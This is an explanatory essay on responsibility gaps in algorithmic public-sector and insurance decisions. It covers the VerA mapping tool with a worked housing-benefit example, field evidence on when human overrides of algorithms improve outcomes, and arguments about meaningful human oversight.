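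The case has not reached trial. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations and argued that the plaintiffs should not be allowed to represent other patients. The court has not yet decided that point. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. On 1 September she extended one of the earlier deadlines and told both sides to propose new dates for others, so the trial may be delayed.

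### How much of the harm came from the software?

In each organisation, someone inside raised the problem years before the public learned of it. DSS's lawyers gave their advice, Palmen wrote her memo, and NaviHealth's case managers complained to their supervisors, if the reporting is accurate. None of them could change the policy or the system. They already had the necessary knowledge, so more training would not have closed these gaps. They needed someone with authority who was obliged to respond.

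Appeals were a poor substitute for clear responsibility. An Australian tribunal could cancel a debt and an American judge could order payment for a nursing home, but neither decision required the organisation to look for other people with the same problem. This is why the "wholesale bias" that Adensamer and colleagues describe is so persistent. An organisation that loses many similar appeals has good evidence of a fault in its system, but only if someone has the job of comparing them.

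We can separate the software's contribution to the harm from that of policy and management by asking what would have happened if people had applied the same rules by hand.

| Case | What the software affected | What people in charge decided |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | How many debts the department could raise | To treat averaged income as proof and make recipients disprove it |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Which families came under review | To reclaim a whole year's benefit over small errors, and to investigate families as groups |
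| UnitedHealth (disputed) | The predicted discharge date | Whether to set targets for staying close to it, and how to treat exceptions |

The fault in Robodebt was in the rule, so a clerk applying it by hand would have produced the same kind of false debts. But the clerk would have produced far fewer and might have phoned an employer before sending a demand. Automation mainly increased the scale and removed the person most likely to notice that the results made no sense.

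The model mainly affected which families the Dutch department penalised, and it selected them partly by nationality. The penalties would have been just as harsh if the department had picked files at random. A fair model would have ended the discrimination, but it would not have helped parents who lost a year's benefit over a missing signature.

The evidence on UnitedHealth does not yet allow such a clear division. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the model was useful and that the problem was how managers applied it. The court's 2026 order cites a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the company adopted the model and NaviHealth's way of managing claims together, so we cannot tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.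 The records of staff targets and discipline that UnitedHealth now has to produce could help separate their effects.

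## How can an organisation map who does, answers for and controls what?

In the Robodebt, childcare benefit and UnitedHealth cases, people who saw a problem could not change the policy or the system that caused it. An organisation can look for such mismatches before it introduces a system by writing down who does each task, who is responsible if something goes wrong and who has the power to act. The chart managers most often use for this covers tasks and responsibilities but not power.

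### What a RACI chart leaves out

A responsibility assignment matrix is a table with tasks down the side, people or roles along the top, and a letter in each cell showing how that person takes part. In the best-known version, RACI, R (responsible) marks whoever does the work, and A (accountable) marks the person who ultimately answers for it and approves it. C (consulted) marks people who give their opinion, and I (informed) marks people who only hear how the work is going. Managers usually want exactly one A in each row.

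Suppose a town's housing-benefit office is about to introduce software that scores each claim for likely errors and recommends either paying it or holding it for more evidence. A caseworker decides. Part of the office's RACI chart might look like this:

| Task | Caseworkers | Team leader | Director | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide claims | R | A | I | |
| Check whether the scores are accurate | C | R | A | C |
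| Update the model | I | C | A | R |

Every row has one A and at least one R, so the chart is complete by the usual rules. If the contract lets the vendor choose when to update the model, however, the director answers for updates she cannot order, and the chart does not show this. Her A implies that she approves the finished work, but that is of little use if the vendor never starts it, or if she wants to switch the system off in the meantime.

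Variants of RACI add letters for people who support, verify or sign off the work. The added letters also describe how someone takes part in a task, not what that person can change or stop.

### The questions in VerA

Adensamer and colleagues developed VerA, a prototype online questionnaire that also maps who holds power. Its name combines the German words for responsibility and algorithms. The questionnaire accompanies written guidelines for employers and works councils, which represent employees within a company.

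The guidelines recommend listing everyone's tasks and responsibilities before and after the system arrives, and setting up formal channels for complaints from inside and outside the organisation. Under the guidelines, the system should also be understandable, transparent, documented and possible to modify.

VerA has five blocks of questions:

1. Which people or groups have anything to do with the system? Their names, together with "nobody", become the possible answers in the other blocks.
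2. Who carries out each of seven task areas: deciding whether to introduce the system, fitting it into the organisation's procedures (implementation), developing it, using it, keeping it secure, managing its data and evaluating it?
3. Who has to solve the problem and bear the consequences if the system misses its targets, fits badly into the organisation's procedures, leads to data protection complaints or suffers a security breach, or if people use it incorrectly?
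4. Who may halt the system, change its implementation and practical use, correct entries in the database, or introduce security measures?
5. Which parties have channels for communication and internal complaints between them?

The third block covers responsibility and accountability together. If the IT unit repairs a fault and the director answers for it to the town council, the user has to choose one of them or enter both.

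### Six checks

VerA then runs six checks on the answers and lists possible problems. The checks are simple enough to write as relations between sets:

- T(a) is the set of parties who carry out task area a.
- R(i) is the set of parties responsible for issue i.
- M(i) is the set of parties who carry out the task area that issue i belongs to.
- P(i) is the set of parties who hold the power needed to deal with issue i.
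- C is the set of pairs of parties that have a channel between them, and N is the set of pairs that need one.

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, which here means the answer was "nobody". X − Y means the members of X that are not in Y, and X ∩ Y means the members they share.

| Check | VerA flags a problem if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T(a) = ∅ | Nobody has the task |
| 2 | T(evaluation) ∩ T(a) ≠ ∅ for any other task area a | The evaluator also does other work on the system |
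| 3 | R(i) − M(i) ≠ ∅ | Someone is responsible for an area without having the task |
| 4 | R(i) = ∅, or R(i) has more than one member | Nobody is responsible, or several parties are |
| 5 | R(i) − P(i) ≠ ∅ | Someone is responsible without the power to act |
| 6 | N − C ≠ ∅ | Two parties lack a channel they need |

Check 5 identifies employees who lack authority, which a RACI chart cannot do. Lack of authority is one of the three problems that motivated the tool. Checks 1 and 4 identify unassigned work and responsibility.

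A flag in VerA doesn't always indicate a fault. Adensamer and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented recruitment firm, where one of the owners manages a system's data and security and is also to help evaluate the system. VerA flags this as a possible conflict of interest, but it may be harmless. The overlap in responsibility for targets described earlier comes from the same example and may be harmless too.

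### The housing-benefit office fills in the form

Seven parties have something to do with the housing-benefit software: the director, the team leader, the caseworkers, the IT unit, the vendor, the data protection officer and internal audit. Their first answers about tasks are these:

| Task area | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to introduce and keep the system | Director |
| Implementation | Nobody |
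| Development | Vendor |
| Practical use | Caseworkers |
| System security | IT unit |
| Data management | IT unit |
| Evaluation | Vendor |

The director thought the vendor's installation fee covered implementation, but it covers only the software. The vendor evaluates the system because the contract includes a free annual performance report.

The next table combines the answers about responsibility and power. Checks 3 and 5 require each issue to have a matching task area and a matching power. This example uses its own matching, which may differ from the one programmed into VerA.

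| Issue | Responsible | Matching task area | Matching power | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | Director, team leader | Deciding whether to keep the system | Halt the system | Director |
| Poor fit with procedures | Team leader | Implementation | Change implementation and use | IT unit |
| Data protection complaints | Data protection officer | Data management | Correct database entries | IT unit |
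| Security breaches | Nobody | System security | Introduce security measures | IT unit |
| Incorrect use | Caseworkers | Practical use | Change implementation and use | IT unit |

Someone may have to stop a system that keeps missing its targets, so that issue goes with the power to halt it. A data protection complaint often concerns a wrong record, so it goes with the power to correct entries. Poor fit and incorrect use both call for a change in how the office works with the system, so they share one power, and four powers are enough for the five issues.

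The last block is about channels. Seven parties form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and this example takes the strict view that every pair needs a channel. The office has ten:

| | Team leader | Caseworkers | IT unit | Vendor | Data protection officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team leader | | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Caseworkers | | | No | No | No | No |
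| IT unit | | | | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vendor | | | | | No | No |
| Data protection officer | | | | | | Yes |

The caseworkers will see more wrong recommendations than anyone else, but they can report them only to the team leader. If he does nothing, nobody else hears about them.

### Running the checks

Missed targets show how the fifth check works. The director and the team leader are both responsible, but only the director can halt the system:

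R − P = {director, team leader} − {director} = {team leader}

The result is not empty, so the team leader is responsible for something he lacks the power to deal with. Running all six checks this way produces 22 flags.

| Check | Problems found | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody does the implementation | 1 |
| 2 | The vendor evaluates the system it develops | 1 |
| 3 | Responsible without the task: team leader (missed targets and poor fit), data protection officer (complaints) | 3 |
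| 4 | Nobody is responsible for security breaches, and two parties are responsible for missed targets | 2 |
| 5 | Responsible without the power: team leader (missed targets and poor fit), data protection officer (complaints), caseworkers (incorrect use) | 4 |
| 6 | Eleven of the 21 pairs have no channel | 11 |

The number of flags is a poor measure of how serious the problems are. Half of the flags are about channels, and a missing channel between caseworkers and the IT unit matters more than one between the vendor and internal audit. One omission can also cause two flags. For example, nobody does the implementation, so check 1 flags the empty task and check 3 flags the team leader, who is responsible for an area that isn't among his tasks.

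Security breaches, by contrast, pass checks 3 and 5 only because nobody is responsible for them. If R is empty, R − P is empty too, whoever holds the power. The office therefore has to fill the gaps found in check 4 and then rerun the other checks.

### Repairing the map

Where responsibility exceeds control, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sees two coherent options. An organisation can give the role the authority, access, tools and time it lacks, or move the responsibility to a role that already has them. Her book is about operating AI systems that write software, but the choice is the same in a benefit office, which here uses both options:

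- The team leader takes on the implementation and gains the power to change how the office uses the system. The IT unit keeps this power as well.
- Internal audit replaces the vendor as evaluator.
- The director alone is responsible for missed targets.
- The IT unit becomes responsible for security breaches.
- The IT unit also takes over responsibility for data protection complaints, and the data protection officer advises it.
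- Responsibility for incorrect use moves from the caseworkers to the team leader. Otherwise every caseworker would need the power to change the rules for the whole office.
- A shared fault log lets any party send a report or complaint to any other. The contract obliges the vendor to use it too.

The second run finds one flag, which the repairs themselves caused. The team leader is now responsible for incorrect use, but only the caseworkers have the task of using the system:

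R − M = {team leader} − {caseworkers} = {team leader}

Supervisors are often responsible for work that others do, but nobody has yet told the team leader to watch how the caseworkers use the scores. The office therefore treats the result as a real gap, adds supervising the system's use to his tasks and runs the checks a third time.

| Issue | Responsible | Who does the matching task | Who holds the matching power |
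|---|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | Director | Director | Director |
| Poor fit with procedures | Team leader | Team leader | Team leader, IT unit |
| Data protection complaints | IT unit | IT unit | IT unit |
| Security breaches | IT unit | IT unit | IT unit |
| Incorrect use | Team leader | Caseworkers, team leader | Team leader, IT unit |

The vendor still develops the system, and internal audit's only task is to evaluate it. Someone now works in each of the seven task areas, and each issue has exactly one responsible party, which has both the task and the power. The log connects all 21 pairs, and none of the six checks shows a problem.

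This result depends on which power is matched with which responsibility. If responsibility for missed targets were matched with the power to change how the office uses the system, check 5 would flag the director, because that power belongs to the team leader and the IT unit. In practice, she could tell the team leader to make the change. The German description of the check allows for this, since Adensamer and colleagues ask there whether the responsible party can have changes made in its area. In the English version, they ask whether the party is authorised to make them. Before filling in the form, an office should decide whether the right to give an order counts as power. If it does, the director also needs to know that the order would reach someone able to carry it out.

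### What the checks cannot detect

VerA's six checks only compare lists of names, so they do not test knowledge, time or workload. The repaired map would look the same whether or not the caseworkers had been trained, and whether each had ten claims a day to decide or 40. Adensamer and colleagues do list missing knowledge as the first of their three problems, and their guidelines cover whether people can understand the system.

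In the example, the repairs may even have made matters worse. The team leader gained two tasks, implementing the system and supervising its use, and lost none. If each takes three hours a week and he has only four hours to spare, he will neglect one or do both badly.

An office could add two checks of its own. Let K(i) be the parties with the training and information to recognise issue i, and H(i) those with enough hours to deal with it. The office would then check whether any party in R(i) is missing from K(i) or from H(i). K is harder to fill in than the other sets, because a manager may believe that a two-hour course was enough. The office could give the team leader ten past claims with known errors and count how many errors he finds, which would be better evidence than his attendance record.

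VerA also treats a group as a single party. In the recruitment example, two named owners who share responsibility for the targets set off a warning, but an IT unit of 30 people does not, even though everyone in the unit may assume that a colleague is dealing with the security breach. The office can avoid this by entering a named person wherever a group is responsible for an issue.

VerA's four powers also do not include overriding a recommendation on an individual claim, so VerA would raise no flag if a caseworker had to follow every score. It does not cover who can order a change to the model either, so the housing-benefit office could pass all six checks with the contract that let the vendor choose when to update the model.

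Check 5 can also lead to a bad fix, because the easiest way to pass it is to move responsibility to whoever already has the power, as the office did with data protection complaints. If a claimant complains that the IT unit recorded her rent wrongly, the IT unit will now handle the complaint. VerA tests whether the evaluation is independent but does not apply the same test to complaints. It would be safer to leave complaints with the data protection officer and give her the right to have a record corrected within a few days, which would also pass check 5 under the German wording. Check 3 would still flag the officer because she does not manage the data, but the office would have good reason to ignore that flag.

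The earlier cases show two further limits. Robodebt's central fault was that nobody confirmed that the finished design was lawful. None of VerA's five issues covers this, as they mention the law only in connection with data protection. The two Australian departments could therefore have filled in the whole form and still missed the fault. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen sent her memo to her managers through an existing channel, but Check 6 covers only whether a channel exists, not whether anyone has to reply. The fault log in the example will help only if each entry has a named recipient and a deadline, and someone follows up the entries that stay open.

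### How good is the evidence for mapping?

Adensamer and colleagues planned to test VerA and the guidelines in case studies, but had to shelve the studies because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Instead, they discussed their work with researchers from several disciplines and with representatives of Austria's Chamber of Labour and the Federation of Austrian Industries. These discussions were mainly about whether the guidelines were practicable and the tool was usable. They can help to remove confusing questions, but they cannot establish that using VerA leaves an organisation with fewer responsibility gaps or leads it to treat people better.

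Adensamer and colleagues describe the tool's output as a selection of potential problems and a starting point for deeper analysis. The developers intended to use feedback from companies to improve both the tool and the guidelines, according to *Responsible Use of Algorithms*, an announcement by St. Pölten UAS, the Austrian university where Klausner works.

Adensamer and colleagues also assume a hierarchical organisation with department heads, a fair number of employees and some division of labour, in which different people build and use the system. They warn that VerA may not suit small or very flat organisations. In a firm of three people who all work on the system, check 2 would flag anyone who evaluated it. Even in their invented recruitment firm, the tool cannot settle where the temporary working group that runs the project belongs in the firm's structure.

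A recent pilot of a related method suggests that the division of labour can be unclear in large organisations too. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for outside experts to assess an AI system and how an organisation built it. The procedure includes a responsibility assignment matrix for recording how involved each of six groups, from leaders to affected communities, should be at each stage of a system's life. They left the cells blank because the right level of involvement differs between systems.

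Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency with more than 1,000 employees. Three of the seven people they interviewed there were each a designer, developer and deployer of the tool. Such people would be hard to place in a map that assigns each task to a separate party, although VerA lets the user enter the same name several times.

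The interviews also revealed a problem that a table of names would have missed. One employee who used the housing tool wanted concrete information on its effects but said there was no way to get it. In VerA's terms, this person could have had the right task, the right responsibility and every power on the list, and still lacked this information.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They applied their own method, looked back at existing projects and did not compare the method with any other. Part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance work. The pilot also does not test VerA, because their matrix records involvement and has no separate place for the power to halt or change a system. The pilot does give some reason to think an organisation should talk to the people on its map instead of leaving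 one manager to fill it in.

### Having people use their powers

A map shows who has formal authority according to whoever filled it in. To check whether people have that authority in practice, the organisation can ask each person to use the power listed next to their name. Jarmak recommends choosing a real action and having each accountable person try to reject it, limit its scope, stop it or reverse it. They should use their ordinary accounts, because a test run from an administrator's account shows only what an administrator can do.

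Jarmak treats authority, access, tools and time as separate requirements, any one of which can be missing. An employee may have the right to cancel an action but no access to the information showing that she should. Or she may have the right, the information and a suitable button, but too little time before the action becomes irreversible.

In the housing-benefit office, four short exercises would cover the powers in VerA:

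| Power | Who tries it | What the office should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the system | Director | How long it takes until the recommendations disappear, and whether caseworkers can carry on without them |
| Change implementation and use | Team leader | Whether his own login lets him require a second look at borderline scores |
| Correct database entries | IT unit | Whether the corrected rent is still there after the nightly data import |
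| Introduce security measures | IT unit | Whether blocking an account also blocks the vendor's remote access |

Suppose the director orders a halt and learns that only the vendor can carry it out, and that the vendor has three working days to do so. If the office decides 150 claims a day, caseworkers could decide another 450 with the faulty recommendations on their screens. The map correctly shows that she has the authority to halt the system, but she also needs either a contract that requires the vendor to act faster or a way for her own office to turn the system off. Until she has one of these, the office could tell caseworkers to disregard the recommendations as soon as she orders a halt.

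The office should run most of these exercises on a test copy with invented claimants, since a failed test on the live system could delay somebody's rent. Jarmak gives the same advice for tests that deliberately disable part of a safeguard. She also recommends checking every route by which a rejected action might still go ahead. In one of her own systems, a queue was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them, but scripts could bypass it when components were missing. A map would not have revealed this problem, because the queue existed and had an owner.

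Second, she recommends asking people how they think the arrangement works and comparing their answers with the rules and with what the system does. Useful questions include who could have stopped a particular action, what happens after someone rejects it, and what happens if the person in charge is unavailable. The last question would show the housing-benefit office that nobody can halt the system while the director is on holiday. VerA would not flag this, because one name is enough to fill the field.

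Jarmak admits that little research supports this audit. She relies on one conceptual paper about responsibility and control and one study of 103 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance features, and neither is about offices or software teams. The case for having people try out their powers rests mostly on common sense, as it does for fire drills. A successful trial shows that a person could act on that day with the permissions they had then, but not that they would recognise a real fault or dare to halt a system their superiors had just paid for.

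The results also go out of date. In both projects that Kim and colleagues examined, the team had changed and knowledge had been lost, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. Jarmak advises repeating the practical test whenever permissions, procedures or ways of recovering from errors change. For the housing-benefit office, such changes would include a new vendor contract, a replacement rent database and a new director, who may have the authority to halt the system but not the password.

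## Should front-line staff get more authority or less responsibility?

The housing-benefit office closed some of its gaps by giving the team leader new powers, and others by moving responsibility away from the caseworkers. Both remedies satisfy the principle that responsibility must not exceed authority, so an organisation cannot use that principle to choose between them. The choice depends mainly on whether staff would use more power well, and on what it would take to give them that power in practice.

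### The argument for each remedy

The best reason to give the town hall's clerk more authority is that she could then act at once on what she learns about an applicant. If she phones the elderly man with the low energy bill and learns that he needs help, she could approve his application that afternoon. A manager who studies monthly figures would discover the problem only after the man had gone without the money.

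Authority also gives the clerk a reason to phone people. If nothing she learned could change a refusal, she would probably stop calling. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can leave a choice to an employee or an AI system. The AI's choices may fit the organisation's aims better, but the employee has to be motivated to find out what each option is worth. When the organisation needs that effort, it is more likely to let the employee decide, and it may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

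One argument for moving responsibility away from front-line staff is that a clerk cannot see some of the system's errors. Whoever chose the model and the threshold can test them on thousands of old applications and correct a fault for everybody. If a town holds the clerk responsible for the system's errors, the manager who bought the system also has less reason to pay for a better one.

Organisations can misuse either remedy. A town might add an override button, change nothing else, and then blame the clerk for not pressing it. Or it might take away so much of her responsibility that she only passes on decisions, as the bank employees did with loans, and nobody who meets applicants has a duty to notice mistakes.

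### When overrides help

Suppose each decision has a right and a wrong answer. Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that staff catch, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that staff wrongly overturn. Overrides increase the number of right decisions if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Take 1,000 applications, of which the system gets 50 wrong. The clerks catch 30 of the 50, so *e* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.6. If they also overturn 2 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, they spoil 19 decisions, and the town gains

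30 − 19 = 11 right decisions

If they overturn 4 percent, they spoil 38, and the result is

30 − 38 = −8

The clerks are equally able to catch errors in both cases. They break even if they overturn 30 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 3.2 percent. A clerk could easily overturn more than that without feeling careless.

The condition is met when more than half of all overrides are right. In the first case 30 of 49 are right, and in the second 30 of 68. The town can estimate this share without knowing the system's error rate by having an experienced colleague decide a sample of the overridden applications again, without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample would not include the 20 errors that the clerks missed.

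A better system makes the condition harder to meet. If it gets only 10 recommendations in 1,000 wrong, clerks with the same habits correct six errors but wrongly override about 20 correct recommendations (2 percent of 990), adding about 14 errors overall. Staff whose overrides were useful with an old system may therefore do harm with a more accurate one unless they override less often.

The condition also gives equal weight to all wrong decisions. Suppose that refusing an eligible household does two units of harm and paying an ineligible one does one. If the 30 errors the clerks caught were wrongful refusals, and the 38 they introduced were wrongful payments, they prevented 60 units of harm and caused 38. A town that weighs errors this way could let clerks overturn refusals freely but ask for a second opinion before they overturn an approval.

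### Did people override the right cases?

Field studies of older systems had very different results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found in *Discretion in Hiring* that managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse recruits. The study covered 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went unhired, and adjusted for the size and quality of each group of applicants. The records from after the test was introduced cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires.

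The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because half the workers left within 99 days and the firms had paid for their training. The test lengthened stays by about 25 percent. But among managers at the same location, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6 to 7 percent shorter. The managers do not appear to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher output, since exceptions did not bring noticeably more productive workers at the firms that recorded hourly output.

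Hoffman and colleagues did not assign discretion at random. They also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been green applicants who turned the job down. As a check, they looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4 percent longer than the yellows, a difference that could have been due to chance.

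Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, found that restaurant inspectors in a large American city also preferred their own judgement during an eight-week pilot in early 2016. Each inspector first ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The city then mixed these in random order with the top choices of two algorithms and asked inspectors to work down the list. One algorithm averaged past violations, while the other also used data from the review site Yelp.

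| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share that inspectors visited |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inspector | 293 | 58% |
| Only the Yelp-based algorithm | 108 | 27% |
| Only the simple algorithm | 97 | 29% |

The restaurants that only inspectors had picked averaged 6.8 violation points. The algorithms' picks averaged about five points more, equivalent to one more serious violation. The two algorithms did about equally well.

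Inspectors had other things to consider, such as travel time, and said afterwards that the recommendations ignored distance. But they often drove past a closer restaurant that an algorithm had recommended. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that inspectors favoured overdue inspections or more serious violations. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes that inspectors overrode recommendations partly to serve other goals, but without improving outcomes. Nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were, so the pilot cannot show exactly how many violations the city missed by letting inspectors choose.

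Call workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The tool marked an investigation as mandatory for the highest-risk reports, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. For over a year, a fault fed the tool wrong data, such as zeros for parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

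When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, call workers sent almost 60 percent of the reports for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of other reports with scores in that range. Investigators offered services to more than half of the underrated families they visited, but to 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the call workers had recognised real need. The call workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, they still sent 57 percent of the reports for investigation, compared with 66 percent of all reports with that mark.

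These last figures show how hard it can be to apply the override condition to real work. Of every 100 reports with the mandatory mark, workers declined 34. If declining were right only when the mark was wrong, the overrides would have done more good than harm only if more than 17 of those 34 marks were wrong. Workers declined 43 percent of the wrongly marked reports, so about 40 of every 100 marks would have had to be wrong (17/0.43). That seems unlikely, because most displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

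But declining a correctly marked report was not necessarily a mistake. The score estimated long-term risk from administrative records, while workers also had to consider the allegation itself, recent investigations and how many families the county could visit. The study is good evidence that workers could tell some wrong scores from right ones, but it does not establish that their overrides as a whole left children safer.

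### Why some staff override better than others

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the call workers did well partly because they had information besides the score. They heard the caller's account and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They also had time to check those records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The study could not test these explanations separately.

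The hiring managers could draw on interviews, but they generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that discretion may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The inspectors seem to have relied on rules of thumb, such as favouring older businesses, that predicted violations less well than the city's own records.

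People in the same job can also differ greatly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* analysed bail decisions and found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. A rule that stopped all overrides would have improved the average but wasted the best judges' knowledge.

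An employer might therefore want to give more authority only to staff who use it well, but it would need a lot of data to identify them. The town hall clerk in the earlier example makes 1.2 overrides a day, or about 25 a month. If she is right half the time, the share she gets right in a month has a standard error of 10 percentage points. After one month, her team leader could not reliably distinguish her from a colleague who is right 60 percent of the time.

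All these systems date from 2017 or earlier. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) provides more recent field evidence from Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where an algorithm took over case assignment from some managers. In the second half of 2023, the agency had to get through a backlog of cases against companies. It randomly chose which analysts received their cases from a manager and which from an algorithm designed to balance workloads and finish as many cases as possible before their legal deadlines. The data cover 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

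Analysts whose cases were assigned by managers completed about 40 percent of them on time, and those whose cases were assigned by the algorithm completed about 5 percentage points fewer. Fines and the results of appeals were similar in both groups, so the managers' analysts did not appear to be faster because they were careless. Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the difference largely to managers usually giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The agency had hired dozens of temporary staff, some of them after it ran the algorithm, so the algorithm's data could not have included those people's skills.

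The agency also displayed suggested completion dates for some randomly chosen cases. These raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly when a manager had assigned the case, so advice worked well alongside managers' discretion here. But Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test an algorithm whose assignments managers could override, so we cannot tell whether that would have recovered the lost 5 points. The algorithm was a fairly simple scheduling program, and a system with better data on each analyst might have matched the managers.

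### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, doubts that reviewers should be the main safeguard at all. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which he revised in 2022, he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His argument has roughly four steps:

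1. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably, partly because of automation bias, and training does not solve the problem.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem safe enough to adopt.
4. When harm occurs, agencies and vendors can point to the front-line operator who was supposed to prevent it.

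An override right can therefore widen a responsibility gap. The town might buy a system it would otherwise have rejected, on the grounds that its clerks will catch the errors. Green has also pointed to working conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

He proposes *institutional oversight* instead, which would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

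Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He argues that the legal right to have a person decide has failed on all counts, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity, and that the law needs ways to support human agency beyond putting a person in the loop.

The Allegheny study is the obvious counterexample to Green's second step, since the call workers did notice many wrong scores. Green could reply that one well-run hotline doesn't justify 41 policies, and that his proposal would let an agency rely on reviewers if it had similar evidence about its own staff. That reply seems logically right to me, but the hotline case also shows a weakness in his proposal. The fault arose in the live system, so a review before adoption might well have missed it, and someone would still need to notice problems that appear later.

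### What real authority requires

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) sets out criteria for when a person in an automated process has meaningful agency: the time she has for each decision, her qualifications, the information and support she gets, how well the system suits its users, her legal liability, and her authority to change the result. Without meaningful agency, the process is what Wagner calls "quasi-automation", in which a person merely rubber-stamps decisions that are otherwise fully automated. Wagner's examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media.

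Wagner (2025) and his co-authors also ask what options the person has. A clerk who can only accept or reject a recommendation may have to guess, whereas one who can put an application on hold can ask for a missing payslip. Having the right options may still not be enough. At a hearing of the Canadian parliament's ethics committee, published on openparliament.ca, one speaker cited the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, where it was unclear how much control people had and whether it was sufficient.

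The main drawback is likely to be the extra time. If examining an application takes 28 minutes longer than signing it, as in the earlier example, examining all 1,000 takes about 467 extra hours. With a net gain of 11 right decisions, that is about 42 hours for each one. The town could reduce the time by examining only the applications where errors are most likely or most harmful. Examining only the 200 closest to the threshold would take about 93 extra hours, but might leave out the elderly man with a score of 44.

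Clerks also need targets that leave time for this work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them critically.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether call workers who started after the tool arrived would have been as good at spotting wrong scores. If not, they may need training in using other sources of data. The town could give new clerks practice by having them decide one application in ten before they see the score. The clerks could then compare their reasons with the recommendation, and the team leader could see which errors they tend to miss.

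Protection from reprisal matters because a mistaken override is easier to trace to a clerk than a mistaken acceptance. In the example with a net gain of 11, the clerks change 19 correct decisions to wrong ones, and each has a clerk's name on it. The 20 errors they miss look like the system's fault, and the 30 they catch produce no complaints. A team leader who judges clerks by complaints would therefore discourage overrides even though they do more good than harm.

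Gaube and colleagues list willingness to act, along with authority and skill, among the conditions for effective intervention. The town could protect that willingness by judging an override on what the clerk knew at the time and recording the errors she prevented. It should not set a target for the number of overrides, high or low. Requiring approval does not necessarily stop people from overriding, since the call workers declined a third of the mandatory investigations even though they needed a supervisor's consent.

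### What moving responsibility requires

Moving responsibility to managers takes less work per application, but someone still needs time to compare refusals with households' actual circumstances, read the clerks' reasons for overriding and arrange changes with the vendor. Gaube and colleagues call this *systemic oversight*, as distinct from real-time oversight of single outputs. A systemic overseer looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system recalibrated or retrained, while front-line staff report problems they cannot solve themselves.

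The manager needs different training from the clerks because she has to interpret error rates. She also needs their knowledge of applicants, or she may see nothing odd in a rise in refusals among prepayment households. If the town removes the clerks' duty to report errors along with their responsibility for accuracy, she loses her best source of that knowledge.

An official who can suspend a system may need as much protection as the clerks who report its faults. Suspending a system that the director has just bought could damage the official's career, and a clerk who reports a fault may embarrass the manager who approved the system's threshold. A town could therefore let staff send reports to internal audit as well as to the manager responsible.

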